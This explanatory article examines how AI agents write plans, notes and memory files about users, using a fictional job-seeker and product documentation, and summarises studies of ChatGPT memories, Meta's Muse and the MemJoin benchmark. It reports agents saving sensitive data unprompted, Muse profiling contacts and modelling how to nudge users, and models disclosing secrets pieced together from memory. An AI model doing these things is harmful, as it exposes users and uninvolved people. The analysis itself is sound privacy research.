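# User Data in the Plans, Notes and Memory Files That AI Agents Write

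## What an agent is and which files it writes

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a software tool carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again, until the task is finished. People use agents to write software, compile research over several days and keep track of their finances. Such jobs often involve more information than the model can process at once, so as agents work they write to-do lists, working notes and files of facts for the next conversation.

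Much of what agents write down is about the user. A useful plan has to record what the user wants, by when, and what might get in the way, and an agent can record all of this without anyone asking. The user may never open the resulting files, other people may be able to read them, and the files can outlast the conversation they came from.

### The loop, the context window and the session

Dana, a fictional user, works on a laptop that her employer manages. She asks an agent to plan her move to a competitor by March. The plan has to include a lawyer to review the non-compete clause in her contract (a promise not to work for a rival for some time after leaving) and work around a medical appointment in February. The agent opens the contract and finds the clause. It then searches the web for employment lawyers, reads their fee pages and checks Dana's calendar. When it finds that the first lawyer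 has no free slot before April, it searches again.

*Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of agent privacy (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), describes the same cycle in general terms: the model reasons about a goal, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, which developers call the harness, supplies the tools and assembles the text that the model receives at each step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its own coding agent this way, with Claude as the model and Claude Code as the harness around it.

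The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's current models take up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. Hardly anyone types that much to an assistant, but the user writes only some of the text in the window. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the limit covers the developer's instructions, tool descriptions, all messages, documents and images, tool results and the model's own output.

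Tool results are often the largest part of an agent's context. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, reported that a typical task for Manus, a general-purpose agent he helped to build, took around 50 tool calls. Each call added its result to the context, and the harness sent the whole context back to the model at the next step, so the model read about 100 tokens for every one it wrote. Dana's contract might run to forty pages, and the agent also reads a dozen law-firm websites.

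Models recall information less accurately as the amount of text in their context window grows, even when the window still has room. Developers call this context rot. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* attributes it partly to the design of the models, in which every token can relate to every other token. A text of *n* tokens has *n*² such pairs, so doubling the text quadruples the relationships that the model has to track. Models also get less practice with long texts because short ones are more common in their training data. The decline is gradual, and its size varies between models. Schmid, in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, estimated that problems appear somewhere below 256,000 tokens in a million-token window and advised developers to act before reaching that point. Long inputs also cost money at every step, and a larger window only postpones these problems.

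The context window is also emptied when a session ends. A session is one continuous run of an agent with a user. If Dana stops on Tuesday and starts a new session on Thursday, the model has no access to the search for lawyers unless something puts that information back into the window. According to UT Austin's course slides *Repository memory*, knowledge from a session is lost when the session ends unless it is kept in a file.

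### Compaction, and why agents also write files

Compaction is the usual answer to a full window. It replaces old context with a summary, in three steps:

1. The harness notices that the window is nearly full and holds back the user's next message.
2. It passes the conversation so far to the model and asks for a summary.
3. It puts the summary in the place of the old conversation, adds the message it held back, and carries on.

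OpenAI offers the same technique to developers, who can set the number of tokens at which it starts. A variant removes only old tool results, because an agent can fetch a web page again if it needs to.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that Claude Code's summaries keep the user's requests and important pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. Ji regards this loss of detail as a basic problem, because nobody can reliably predict which observation will matter ten steps later and any irreversible compression therefore carries a risk. Dana's agent might keep the March deadline through a compaction but lose the fee that the second lawyer quoted.

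The summary also matters for privacy because it is a derived copy, meaning a summary, note, index or backup that a system makes from earlier data. A derived copy can remain after somebody deletes the earlier data.

Compaction keeps a single conversation going. The agent has to store information outside the window to carry it into a later conversation or to make sure the next summary doesn't drop it, and a file is the simplest place. Anthropic calls this structured note-taking and gives the examples of a to-do list and a file named NOTES.md. Ji's team went further and treated the file system as the agent's real memory, because it has no practical size limit and the agent can read and write it directly. The agent could then drop a long web page from its window as long as it kept the address.

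Files also help within a single session. Manus kept rewriting its to-do list partly so that the goals would reappear at the end of the context, where the model was less likely to overlook them. Schmid reports that this constant rewriting used roughly 30% of the tokens in early versions of Manus, and he recommends a dedicated planner instead. Plan files are common, but not all agents use them.

The idea of a model managing its own external storage is older than most of today's agents. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) cites MemGPT, a 2023 system based on how an operating system divides data between a small working memory and a large disk. The model's context window served as the working memory, and the model called functions to move text between it and an external store.

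### Five kinds of stored text

An agent working on Dana's request may have five kinds of stored text around it. They can all look alike and sit in neighbouring folders, so it helps to distinguish them by author, use and intended lifetime.

| Kind of text | Who writes it | When the agent rereads it | How long it should last | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | People: the user, a team, an employer | Usually at the start of every session | Until someone changes it | "Keep replies short" |
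| Plan file | The agent | Again and again during the task | Until the task is finished | The steps of the move, with dates |
| Scratchpad | The agent | When it needs an earlier finding | Until the run ends | A comparison of lawyers' fees |
| Memory file | The agent | In later sessions, at the start or on demand | Until the user or the agent edits or deletes it | "User is changing jobs in March" |
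| Conversation log | The harness, automatically | When the user resumes the session | As long as the retention settings allow | Everything Dana and the agent wrote |

The agent itself writes plan files, scratchpads and memory files, together called "agent files". The conversation log, or transcript, is the stored record of a session. It contains the user's messages, the agent's replies and often tool output.

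In practice, these categories overlap. A person may write the first version of an instruction file, but Gadgil and colleagues point out that the user may tell the agent to add lasting information from a session, or an add-on to the agent may update the file when a conversation ends. After some months, the file can contain project rules, personal preferences and the agent's observations, and the agent will load all of them as if the user had written every line.

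In the table, "scratchpad" means a file or folder of temporary working notes, not the reasoning a model produces before it answers, which researchers also call a scratchpad. Temporary notes can still leave a record. In the search software OpenSearch, an agent's scratchpad is normally cleared when the run ends, but a developer can still see what the agent wrote and read in the run's execution traces, according to the instructions in OpenSearch's *Scratchpad tools*.

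The lifetimes in the table are only intended ones, and a plan file can outlast its own. The Agent Patterns Catalog's *Todo-List-Driven Autonomous Agent* describes a standard recipe: the agent writes a checklist early on, reads it at each turn, works on the next open item, updates the list and repeats. The recipe makes the file durable so that a run can recover after an interruption, but it includes no step for deleting the list when the last item is done.

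Memory files are designed to last. In Claude Code they can record the user's role and working preferences, corrections the user has made, and deadlines and decisions in ongoing work. Anthropic leaves the model to judge what would be useful in a future conversation. The decision to write something down has moved fairly recently from the user towards the agent. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) says that the company used to encourage users to save memories themselves with a keyboard shortcut, whereas Claude now saves them automatically. An older version of Claude Code's standing instructions also told the model not to create planning documents unless the user asked for them. Anthropic has dropped that rule for its newer models and relies on the model's judgement.

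### Dana's plan file

After an hour of work, the plan file for Dana's move might look like this. Dana and the file are fictional, but the file's form follows the checklist recipe.

```
# Plan: Dana to start at Varley Instruments by 1 March
- [x] Read employment contract. Non-compete: clause 14, 12 months
- [x] Shortlist 3 employment lawyers, max $400 for first call
- [ ] Book lawyer for an evening call, not during work hours
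- [ ] Keep 11 Feb clear: cardiology appointment, may need follow-up
- [ ] Ask Varley if health cover starts on day one
- [ ] Give notice after the bonus arrives on 29 Jan
- [ ] Note: manager does not know yet. Dana worried about being sued
```

It is quite a good plan. Every line is useful, including the last one, which might stop the agent from suggesting that Dana ask a colleague for advice. Dana named the competitor in her first message, and the agent found the clause number in her contract and the word "cardiology" in her calendar. She mentioned the worry about a lawsuit while asking about something else.

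### Why the files are a secondary channel

Dana knowingly takes part in the conversation. She chooses what to type, sees the replies, and can stop. The plan file is a second account of the same facts, which the agent wrote for its own use. This makes agent files a secondary channel, a route by which information about the user can travel alongside the conversation the user is paying attention to. The route can exist without anyone intending harm or concealment.

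Lahjouji and Colaco explain that agents change the problem of protecting privacy. When a language model only answered questions, a developer could check just the answer before it went out. With an agent, sensitive information moves through the queries it sends, the results it retrieves, the details it passes to tools, the text in its scratchpad and the notes in its memory, often well before there is an answer to check. They add that users can observe less of this as agents act more independently. Their survey mostly covers agents that work on databases and document collections, so applying the point to a personal to-do list takes a small inference, but they do list scratchpads and memory among the places where data can leak.

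Different people can read the second account. Dana's conversation goes to the provider, the company that runs the model, and possibly to a deployer, the company or person that builds or runs an application on the provider's model. Her plan file can be read by anyone with access to its folder, and on a laptop her employer manages, this may include people she has good reason not to tell. The second account can also outlast the conversation log. For instance, when Claude Code clears out old conversation logs, it leaves the memory files in place.

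A secondary channel can be visible to the user. Claude Code stores its memories as plain text that the user can read, edit or delete, and it displays a short notice when it saves one. But a notice that the agent has saved two memories does not include their wording. Dana would have to open the file to find out that her plan contains the words "manager does not know yet".

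## How agents write plans and notes and read them back

The model saves a note by sending a request that the harness carries out, and the harness later puts the text back into the context window. Products differ in what triggers this cycle, what goes into the file and how much of it the user notices. Four designs cover most of the range: a memory tool that Anthropic offers to developers, Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own machines and message through apps such as WhatsApp. Most of the details come from the makers' manuals, which are good evidence of how the software works and of its default settings, but contain no figures on how often an agent makes a note or how many of its notes concern the user.

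### Anthropic's memory tool

Suppose Dana uses a career-planning app that runs on Claude. The app has no memory until its developer, the deployer, adds the memory tool to its requests with one short line of configuration. Claude can then request file operations, which the app carries out on storage the developer controls, according to Anthropic's *Memory tool*. Every path starts with `/memories`, but this is only a label, and the actual storage might be a folder for each user or entries in a database. Although the files stay with the deployer, their text passes through Anthropic's model whenever Claude writes or reads them.

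The model has six commands.

| Command | What it does |
|---|---|
| `view` | Lists a folder's files and their sizes, or returns a file with numbered lines |
| `create` | Makes a new file with the given text |
| `str_replace` | Swaps one passage for another, or deletes it if the model gives no replacement |
| `insert` | Adds text after a given line |
| `delete` | Removes a file, or a folder and everything in it |
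| `rename` | Renames or moves a file or folder |

Claude takes notes without waiting for the user to ask. Whenever the memory tool is present, Anthropic automatically adds an instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. The model is told, in capitals, to view its memory directory before doing anything else. It should also record "status / progress / thoughts etc" as it works. The instruction ends with a warning: "ASSUME INTERRUPTION: Your context window might be reset at any moment".

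That warning probably matters most for privacy. A model told that it may lose its context has a reason to write early and to write a lot, and the instruction doesn't separate facts about the task from facts about the person. Developers can narrow the instruction, for instance by telling Claude to write down only what is relevant to a given topic.

On Tuesday evening, then, the agent might save part of Dana's plan with this call:

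```json
{
  "name": "memory",
  "input": {
    "command": "create",
    "path": "/memories/dana_job_move.md",
    "file_text": "# Plan: Dana to start at Varley Instruments by 1 March\n- [x] Read employment contract. Non-compete: clause 14, 12 months\n- [ ] Book lawyer for an evening call, not during work hours\n- [ ] Keep 11 Feb clear: cardiology appointment\n- [ ] Note: manager does not know yet. Dana worried about being sued\n"
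  }
}
```

The app saves the file and returns a one-line confirmation to the model. The tool has no screen of its own, so Dana finds out about the saved file only if the developer chose to display that step. The call also becomes part of the conversation, so an app that keeps conversation logs now has the plan in both the file and the logs.

On Thursday Dana opens a new session and asks what she still has to do. The context window is empty, so Claude follows the standing instruction and calls `view` on the whole directory. The app returns a list of file names and sizes. One name looks relevant, and the model asks for that file:

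```json
{
  "name": "memory",
  "input": {
    "command": "view",
    "path": "/memories/dana_job_move.md"
  }
}
```

The app sends back the text with line numbers, so the entire plan is in the context window again, including the line about Dana's manager. If she had asked for a bread recipe instead, the model would still have listed the directory first. It might not have opened the file, but the name `dana_job_move.md` would have entered the conversation.

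When Dana books the lawyer, the agent can tick off that step with `str_replace`, provided it repeats the old line exactly and that line occurs only once in the file. This lets the agent maintain a plan over weeks without rewriting it. For software projects that run over many sessions, Anthropic recommends that the first session set up a progress log and a checklist before any real work starts. Each later session starts by reading them, and every session updates the log before it ends. An app that copied this pattern for Dana's move would write about her at the end of every session, whether or not the model had judged anything worth remembering.

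### Claude Code

Claude Code has a memory feature called auto memory, which Anthropic leaves on by default for sessions on the user's own computer. Claude writes notes on its own judgement or when the user asks it to remember something. It labels each note "user", "feedback", "project" or "reference". The "reference" label is for pointers to outside information, such as an issue tracker.

Claude leaves out of its notes anything it could work out again from the code, such as how the program is organised. This is a sensible way to keep the notes short, but it means that what remains is mostly information that came from a person, such as her preferences, decisions and deadlines. This is an inference from the rule, and nobody measured it for Anthropic's manual, but it suggests that a coding tool's memory folder may be more personal than people would expect.

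In Claude Code, each project has its own memory folder, which contains an index named MEMORY.md and a separate topic file for each memory. At the start of every conversation, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes (around 4,000 words of English) of the index, whichever comes first. It doesn't load a topic file until Claude opens it.

The program also polices the size of the index. After each write it measures the file, and if the file is close to a limit, it reminds the model to keep one line per entry and move the detail into topic files. If the file is over the limit, the write goes through but the model receives an error telling it to shorten the index, since the next session would lose whatever lies beyond the cut-off. For Dana, the result might be a single line in the index:

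```
- [job-change.md](job-change.md): Dana joining Varley by 1 March, employer not told
```

Claude would see this line in every session she starts in that project, even one about a spreadsheet formula. It would see the cardiology appointment only when it opened `job-change.md`. The split between index and topic files therefore limits what Claude rereads, but it wrote the index line to be informative, so the line reveals much of the secret it summarizes.

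Claude Code shows a notice when it saves memories and another when it reads them, such as "Recalled 2 memories". It also stamps notes with the time they were last written, so Claude and the user can judge how current the facts in them are.

#### Subagents

Claude can hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent with its own context window. A subagent normally starts without the main conversation's memories, except for a fork, which inherits the conversation it branches from. A user or team can also give a subagent its own memory folder, where it keeps a separate MEMORY.md under the same 200-line and 25-kilobyte limits.

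A setting determines the folder's location. Anthropic's *Esplora la directory .claude* lists three choices: a folder in the user's home directory that serves all of that user's projects, a private folder inside the project, and a project folder meant for sharing with the team. With the shared folder, a subagent that reviewed Dana's contract could follow its configuration correctly and still leave its observations in a folder that her colleagues also receive.

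#### Plan files and task lists

Plan files work differently because the user normally asks for one and then reads it. In plan mode, Claude explores the project and writes a proposal, and in most sessions it can't edit the project's files until the user approves. The programmer Ronacher (2025) examined how Claude Code implements this and found that a plan is effectively a Markdown file (plain text with simple formatting marks) that Claude writes into a plans folder, with no further structure.

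When the plan is ready, Claude presents it, and the user can approve it, ask for changes or edit it in a text editor, according to Anthropic. Dana could delete the last line of her plan at this point. Approving the plan also gives the session a title based on it, unless she has already named the session, so a phrase like "Move to Varley by March" could become the title.

The review happens only if the user chooses plan mode. Terminal sessions in current versions of Claude Code usually start in auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions and the user sees few requests for permission. Plan mode was built mainly as a check on what the agent does to the project, and any privacy benefit is a by-product.

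Claude Code also saves task lists for each session in another folder. According to the training site Panaversity, each entry has a subject, a description and a status, and a keyboard shortcut shows or hides the list. Because the list is on disk, the user can clear a crowded context window and carry on from the next open task. Dana's list could therefore remain after the conversation that explained it had been removed.

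#### The session scratchpad

Claude Code gives the model a scratchpad folder for each session. Anthropic intends it for temporary material, such as intermediate results, helper scripts and drafts that don't belong in the project. Claude can create, edit and read files there without asking permission. In Dana's case, the folder might hold a comparison of the lawyers' fees, or a few paragraphs from her contract that the agent saved for reference.

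Skipping the permission prompt for scratchpad notes is practical, since few people want to approve every rough note. But in a session where the user approves file edits, the prompt is also when she would see the text, so skipping it removes that chance to see the agent's least polished writing. The scratchpad is available only when the user signs in with a Claude account and connects directly to Anthropic's service, so a company that runs Claude Code through Amazon's or Google's cloud doesn't get it.

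### Codex: notes from finished conversations

OpenAI took a different approach with Codex. Besides anything the agent writes during a task, a background process goes through old conversations, which Codex calls threads, and makes notes from them. OpenAI's *Memories* gives the starting setting as off, and at launch the feature wasn't available in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. Once a user turns it on, the process runs like this:

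1. Codex waits until nobody has used a thread for a while. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Memories*, gives the default as six hours. It passes over very short threads and those still in progress.
2. A model reads the thread and extracts what might help later, such as stable preferences, recurring workflows and known pitfalls. Codex redacts secrets from the generated text.
3. A further step merges the extracts from different threads. Users can assign separate models to the extraction and the merging.
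4. Codex saves the results in a memory folder. The folder contains a short summary, a searchable register of insights, a recap of each thread and some temporary working files.
5. In later sessions, Codex inserts the summary into the system prompt. The agent can search the register for more.

Codex may make its notes on Tuesday's conversation while Dana is asleep, so she may not notice it happening. The model that writes the notes has the finished thread and can pick out a pattern that no single message contained, for example that she only asks about the move after working hours.

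Before this happens, Dana can use the command `/memories` to choose separately whether Codex may use existing memories in the current thread and whether it may make new ones from that thread. She could let the agent use existing memories of her writing style while keeping the job move out of future notes, if she thinks of it during the conversation. OpenAI advises against relying mainly on editing the memory files by hand, because Codex generates and updates them itself. Anthropic, by contrast, presents editing as a normal way to manage Claude Code's memories.

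Another setting excludes from memory any thread in which the agent used web search or certain outside tools. Vaughan's sample configuration has it switched off. With it off, the results of Dana's search for lawyers could feed into memory along with her own words. Switching it on would exclude the whole thread, including the useful preferences in it.

### From the screen: Chronicle and Computer History

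A conversation contains only what the user typed and what the agent looked up. OpenAI has twice extended Codex's memory to also cover what the user does elsewhere on the computer.

The earlier version, Chronicle, was an optional preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers on Macs. It took screenshots and periodically started a temporary Codex session to summarise recent activity. That session could receive selected screenshots, text extracted from them, timing information and the paths of local files, according to OpenAI's *Chronicle*. Chronicle saved the summaries as Markdown notes in a subfolder of Codex's memory folder. If it had captured an email from Varley's recruiter on Dana's screen, Varley could have ended up in those notes even if Dana had never mentioned it to the agent.

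OpenAI launched a replacement called Computer History on 13 August 2026 (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Business*, 2026). It logs interaction events and takes no screenshots or sound recordings. Vaughan, in *Computer History*, lists the events as switches between apps, clicks, typing activity and movement between web pages. The software collects them through the Mac's accessibility interface, which screen readers for blind users also use. Vaughan says the notes summarise typing without reproducing it word for word.

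The events stay on the Mac for up to 48 hours. IT Brief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's servers process them in a temporary Codex session, and that the resulting notes are kept on the Mac as plain text. Computer History is off by default and requires Codex's memory feature. In a ChatGPT Business workspace, an administrator must allow it before members can opt in. Users choose which apps and websites it covers. OpenAI made it available to Business users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom a week after the launch.

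MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History* includes part of a real note. The software produced one every ten minutes, each with a title, a description and a list of apps. The published note covered part of a morning the reviewer spent writing the review itself. It named the document, the program they were writing in, the web page they had consulted and a person they had briefly exchanged messages with. It also recorded that a screenshot was waiting to upload and that the upload had not visibly finished. A separate list was headed "Important non-obvious context about the user".

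The full note ran to almost 700 words. If every ten-minute note were that long, an eight-hour day would produce more than 30,000 words. The note came from one person's first few hours with the feature, so its length and detail may not be typical. Still, it shows that a note can be specific without including screenshots. A note on Dana's evening could copy none of her sentences and still record that she read her employment contract, exchanged messages with a named recruiter and then looked at a cardiology clinic's website.

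When a later question to ChatGPT or Codex calls for the notes, the app adds their text to the request and sends it to OpenAI. In the MacStories test, Codex correctly answered questions about the day's work and about the exchange of messages with someone who had no part in turning on the feature.

The software's writes appear in a timeline where, according to 9to5Mac, users can inspect entries, open the file behind each one and remove items. The timeline is a better record than a bare notice that something was saved, but it is in the app's settings, away from the work that the notes describe.

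### OpenClaw

OpenClaw combines several of these methods and applies them to a person's life rather than a software project. Everything its agent remembers between sessions is in files on disk, mostly Markdown files in a workspace folder. `IDENTITY.md` describes the agent's name and manner, `SOUL.md` its persona and limits, and `USER.md` the user. Long-term facts and decisions go into `MEMORY.md`. The agent also keeps dated notes, with one or more files for each day.

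The first write happens during setup, when OpenClaw has the agent ask the user a short series of questions, one at a time, and save the answers in the identity and user files. This is among the easiest of the writes described here for the user to understand, because she answers the questions knowing that the agent is getting to know her.

After that, the agent does much of its writing out of the user's sight. The workspace instructions encourage it to record lasting facts as it works. By default, before OpenClaw compacts a conversation that has grown too long, it also runs a silent turn, called a "memory flush", that reminds the agent to save anything important. This turn uses a private copy of the conversation, and its messages never appear in the user's chat, but the files the agent writes during it are as permanent as any others.

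A second background process, which OpenClaw calls dreaming, is also on by default. It runs on a schedule and chooses which short-term notes to add to `MEMORY.md`. Each note has to pass tests based on a score, how often the agent has recalled it and how varied the queries that led to it were. A model then helps merge the chosen notes with the file's existing contents. The process can't move material from untrusted sources into long-term memory, and it writes a summary in `DREAMS.md` for the user to review.

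The tests favour facts that matter in many different situations. That makes sense for a personal assistant, but Dana's secret job move is one of these facts. It affects her calendar, savings and health insurance, and what the agent may say in an email to a colleague. If the agent looks it up for each of these, the move will be a strong candidate for permanent memory.

OpenClaw also advises that notes affecting later actions should record when it is safe to act, what the agent should avoid, when the restriction ends and, where it matters, who the source is. For example, the agent might write: "Do not contact anyone at Dana's employer about the move until she gives notice after 29 January. Source: Dana." This note is safer than one that records only that she is leaving, because it could prevent an email that reveals her plans to her employer too early. However, anyone else who reads it also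 learns more about her.

#### How the text comes back

According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, the program inserts the identity, user and long-term memory files into the system prompt on the first turn of a new session. If a file is too long, the agent receives a shortened copy and the full version stays on disk. When the user starts over with a reset command, the program also loads the notes from today and yesterday. Older notes stay out of the context window until the agent searches for them. OpenClaw tells the agent to load `MEMORY.md` only in the main private session, not in group chats, where other people could see an answer based on it.

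The search can match meaning as well as exact words, so a question about "leaving work" could find a note that mentions only Varley and a start date. To do this, the software converts text into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. OpenClaw uses OpenAI's embeddings by default, but the user can choose another company or a model that runs locally. With the default, the text of Dana's notes would go to OpenAI for conversion even if a different company's model ran her agent.

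OpenClaw can also import memories from Claude Code and Codex. After the user reviews the detected files and confirms, the program copies them into a separate part of the workspace. If Dana did this, the line that Claude Code wrote about her employer would turn up in searches by an agent that also handles her messages. She might not have remembered that the line was there when she approved the import.

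### Who decides, who sees it and where the text comes from

The designs look quite different when one asks what happens at the moment of writing.

| Design | Starting setting | What sets off a write | What the user sees at the time | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory tool | Off until a developer adds it | A standing instruction and the model's judgement | Whatever the app displays | Conversation and tool results |
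| Claude Code memory | On for local sessions | The model's judgement, or the user's request | A short notice | Conversation and tool results |
| Claude Code plan mode | Available when the user chooses it | A request for a plan | The full plan, before approval | Conversation, project files and command output |
| Codex memories | Off | A thread left idle | No step in the conversation | Past threads, possibly with web and tool results |
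| Computer History | Off | Activity on the Mac | Entries in a separate timeline | Activity in the chosen apps and websites |
| OpenClaw memory | On | The model's judgement, an approaching compaction or a schedule | Nothing in the chat during a memory flush | Conversation, tool results and earlier notes |

Apart from plan mode, none of these designs routinely asks the user to approve the wording of a note before the agent can use it. The user agrees to a feature, or doesn't turn it off, and the software then decides what to save each time. With the memory tool, she may not have even that initial choice, because the developer decides whether the app has a memory and whether users can switch it on or off. An off-by-default setting protects people who never turn the feature on. But if someone turned it on in May to save her formatting preferences, the default doesn't stop the agent from saving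 notes about her job search in January.

There's a reasonable case for this arrangement. Approval requests every few minutes would be tiresome, and people tend to click through them. Background processing also lets the software merge duplicates and discard trivia, which could leave fewer notes than constant writing would. But the methods that users notice least also draw on the most material. Codex can go through whole threads after they end, and Computer History works from what the user does when she isn't talking to an agent.

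The origin of the text matters because people can only hold back what they know they are giving. Dana typed the competitor's name, and the agent took the word "cardiology" from her calendar, but her plan doesn't show that they came from different places. The Codex setting that excludes threads with outside material and OpenClaw's check for untrusted sources are both based on origin, but her own calendar is hardly an untrusted source. A careful agent could easily justify keeping "cardiology" because it is accurate and relevant to the plan.

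## What the files say about the user, compared with a conversation log

Dana's plan may put her privacy at as much risk as the conversation log behind it, even though the plan is only about 75 words long. The log contains her forty-page contract, a dozen law-firm websites and everything she typed, so a reader would have to search it for what matters to her. The agent has already picked out those details for the plan, where anyone who opens the file can read them.

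Much of the evidence on what these notes contain comes from ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant. It saves short statements about its users, which OpenAI calls memories, and uses them in later conversations. OpenAI stores them on its own servers, but they otherwise resemble the entries in a memory file. A plan file covers one task rather than a person's life in general, so it is less certain that these results apply to plan files.

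### Memories that ChatGPT users donated

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memories from a group of 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The participants obtained their data from OpenAI under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated it to the researchers. The data included a record of each time ChatGPT saved a memory, so the researchers could trace each memory to the message that prompted it.

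Only 84 of these notes, or 4%, followed a message containing a phrase such as "remember", "save" or "note that". ChatGPT saved the other 96% without any request that the researchers could detect. A search for set phrases will miss some requests, but it would have to miss a great many for participants to have asked for more than a small share of the notes.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the GDPR's definitions and had it label every memory. It labeled 28% as containing personal data, and 7% as containing the kinds of data that the law protects most strictly, such as data about health, religion and political opinions. Of the participants, 54% had at least one memory with strictly protected data, and 35% had at least one about their health. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asked.

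The 28% figure depends heavily on how the memories were labelled. The GDPR counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data, which on a strict reading covers almost every memory in a named account. GPT-4o seems to have picked out the memories that looked personal on their own. When two of the researchers labelled 100 memories by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o 74% of the time.

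Legal categories also leave out much of what makes a note revealing. About half of the memories (52%) described the user's state of mind. One recorded a fear of failure over major career decisions. Of these psychological memories, 73% contained a desire (which included preferences and goals), 16% an intention and 14% an emotion. Plan files exist to record goals and intentions, so the share that describes the user's state of mind would probably be higher there.

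Most of the memories were faithful to what the user had said. GPT-4o compared each one with the user's earlier messages and memories, and rated 77% as stated directly or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." This inference is reasonable and harmless if wrong, but the memory doesn't show that it was inferred. While checking the ratings by hand, the researchers noticed that some low-rated memories probably came from files users had uploaded, which GPT-4o had not seen.

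Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, examined a larger sample that included people in India, Brazil and Pakistan. About 1,200 people had donated their ChatGPT exports, and 766 of them had at least one memory, for a total of 12,112. Garimella had GPT-5 label each one. About 65% contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working, such as a wish for concise replies. The others included these:

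| What the memory contained | Memories | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| A name | 1,770 | 14.6% |
| Identifying details about someone other than the user | 703 | 5.8% |
| An occupation, employer or similar economic detail | 700 | 5.8% |
| A location | 509 | 4.2% |
| A family detail, such as marital status | 452 | 3.7% |
| A highly sensitive matter, such as addiction or domestic violence | 84 | 0.7% |

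Some of the rare cases were serious. Garimella found 23 memories with medical details, including one that listed six drugs, most with their doses. Two memories contained credentials in plain text: the username and password for a student's homework database, and an access token for an analytics account. The users had typed the credentials while asking for help with a problem, and ChatGPT saved them.

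The details about other people came from 205 users, more than a quarter of the sample, and included children's names and ages, spouses' employers and colleagues' opinions of the user. None of those people had agreed to this, and few would have any way of finding out.

Memories can also reveal more in combination than they do singly. Garimella took the 577 users with at least three memories and had GPT-5 judge how easily a stranger could identify each user from all their memories together. GPT-5 rated 83% as medium risk and 13 people as high risk, because their memories combined, for example, a name with an address. Nobody tested these estimates by trying to identify the users. Garimella describes the analysis as a first pass that took a few hours and may contain errors.

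Only 0.6% of the memories in this sample showed any sign that the user had asked for them, compared with 4% in the smaller study. Both analyses relied on the entries in users' exports, which may be incomplete. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) found that the memories five commercial agents displayed to users left out some of what the agents had stored.

### Muse's pages on users and their contacts

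ChatGPT's memories mention other people in passing, but Muse, a personal assistant that Meta released in September 2026, writes about them systematically. It can read a user's email and messages, and its internal instructions tell it to keep pages on the user and on the people who appear in that correspondence, according to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026).

Muse updates these pages every hour and analyses the day's conversations every night. The pages record how the user and each contact met, what interests they share and what they have argued about, along with "tensions and alliances" in the user's social circle. Muse also infers goals that the user has not stated and notes which kinds of prompt the user responds to. One example in its instructions is "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM".

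These pages can describe people who don't use Muse. If the recruiter at Varley had Muse handle her email, Muse could keep a page on Dana that covered how she and Dana met and when Dana hoped to start, even if Dana had never installed the app.

Meta did not dispute these findings. A spokesperson told TIME that Muse remembers what matters most to users, "including information about others that you choose to share", so that it can be helpful. The company said users decide how much access Muse gets and can tell it to forget specific things, but those controls belong to the recruiter, and Dana would have no say in them. Meta also said it doesn't share the data with its advertising system or with other people's Muse agents, although it does collect general lessons from the agents after they remove identifying details.

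Meta is unusually open about how Muse takes notes. TIME found the instructions in files that any Muse user can open, and Meta has said it wants people to be able to see the notes Muse writes. The instructions are good evidence of what Meta designed Muse to record, but they don't show how detailed or accurate a typical user's pages are.

### Secrets that no single conversation contains

Two notes that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when somebody reads them together. Dana's plan mentions a cardiology appointment that may need a follow-up, and the next line has a question about whether Varley's health cover starts on day one. Most readers would conclude that Dana has a heart condition and is afraid of losing treatment, although the plan mentions neither.

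In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built MemJoin, a test of this problem with 288 invented cases. Each case has a secret that links a person to a sensitive service, a place and a date, with the clues spread over four or five conversations. In one case, the first conversation identifies "Wickerway Circuit" as a neighbourhood centre's repayment schedule for people behind on their rent. The second links the user's next payment to a particular sequence of payments, the third links that sequence to Wickerway Circuit, and the fourth gives the date. Three language models checked every case to make sure that no single conversation revealed the secret.

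The user then asks for something ordinary, such as a message to the letting desk about moving a payment date, which doesn't need to mention arrears. The researchers ran each case three times and counted a disclosure if at least two of the three answers stated the whole secret: the person, the service, the place and the date. They tested six memory systems this way, which turned the conversations into notes in different ways and retrieved up to five notes for the final task. The same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote all the answers and was instructed not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need.

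| Memory system | Disclosed with retrieved notes | Disclosed with all notes | Cases disclosed with retrieved notes but not with the full conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 13.9% | 14.9% | 15 |
| LangMem | 5.9% | 6.6% | 1 |
| Mem0 | 9.4% | 14.6% | 9 |
| MemGPT | 11.1% | 14.2% | 13 |
| MemoryBank | 8.7% | 13.9% | 11 |
| SimpleMem | 9.4% | 17.7% | 7 |

When the model received the full conversations, it disclosed the secret in 22.9% of cases, more than with any of the memory systems. It never did so without any history. The memory systems led to fewer disclosures partly because some of their notes had lost the service, the place or the date. A-Mem and MemGPT always gave the model all three, but it still disclosed the secret less often than with the full conversations, probably because their notes had weakened the links between the facts.

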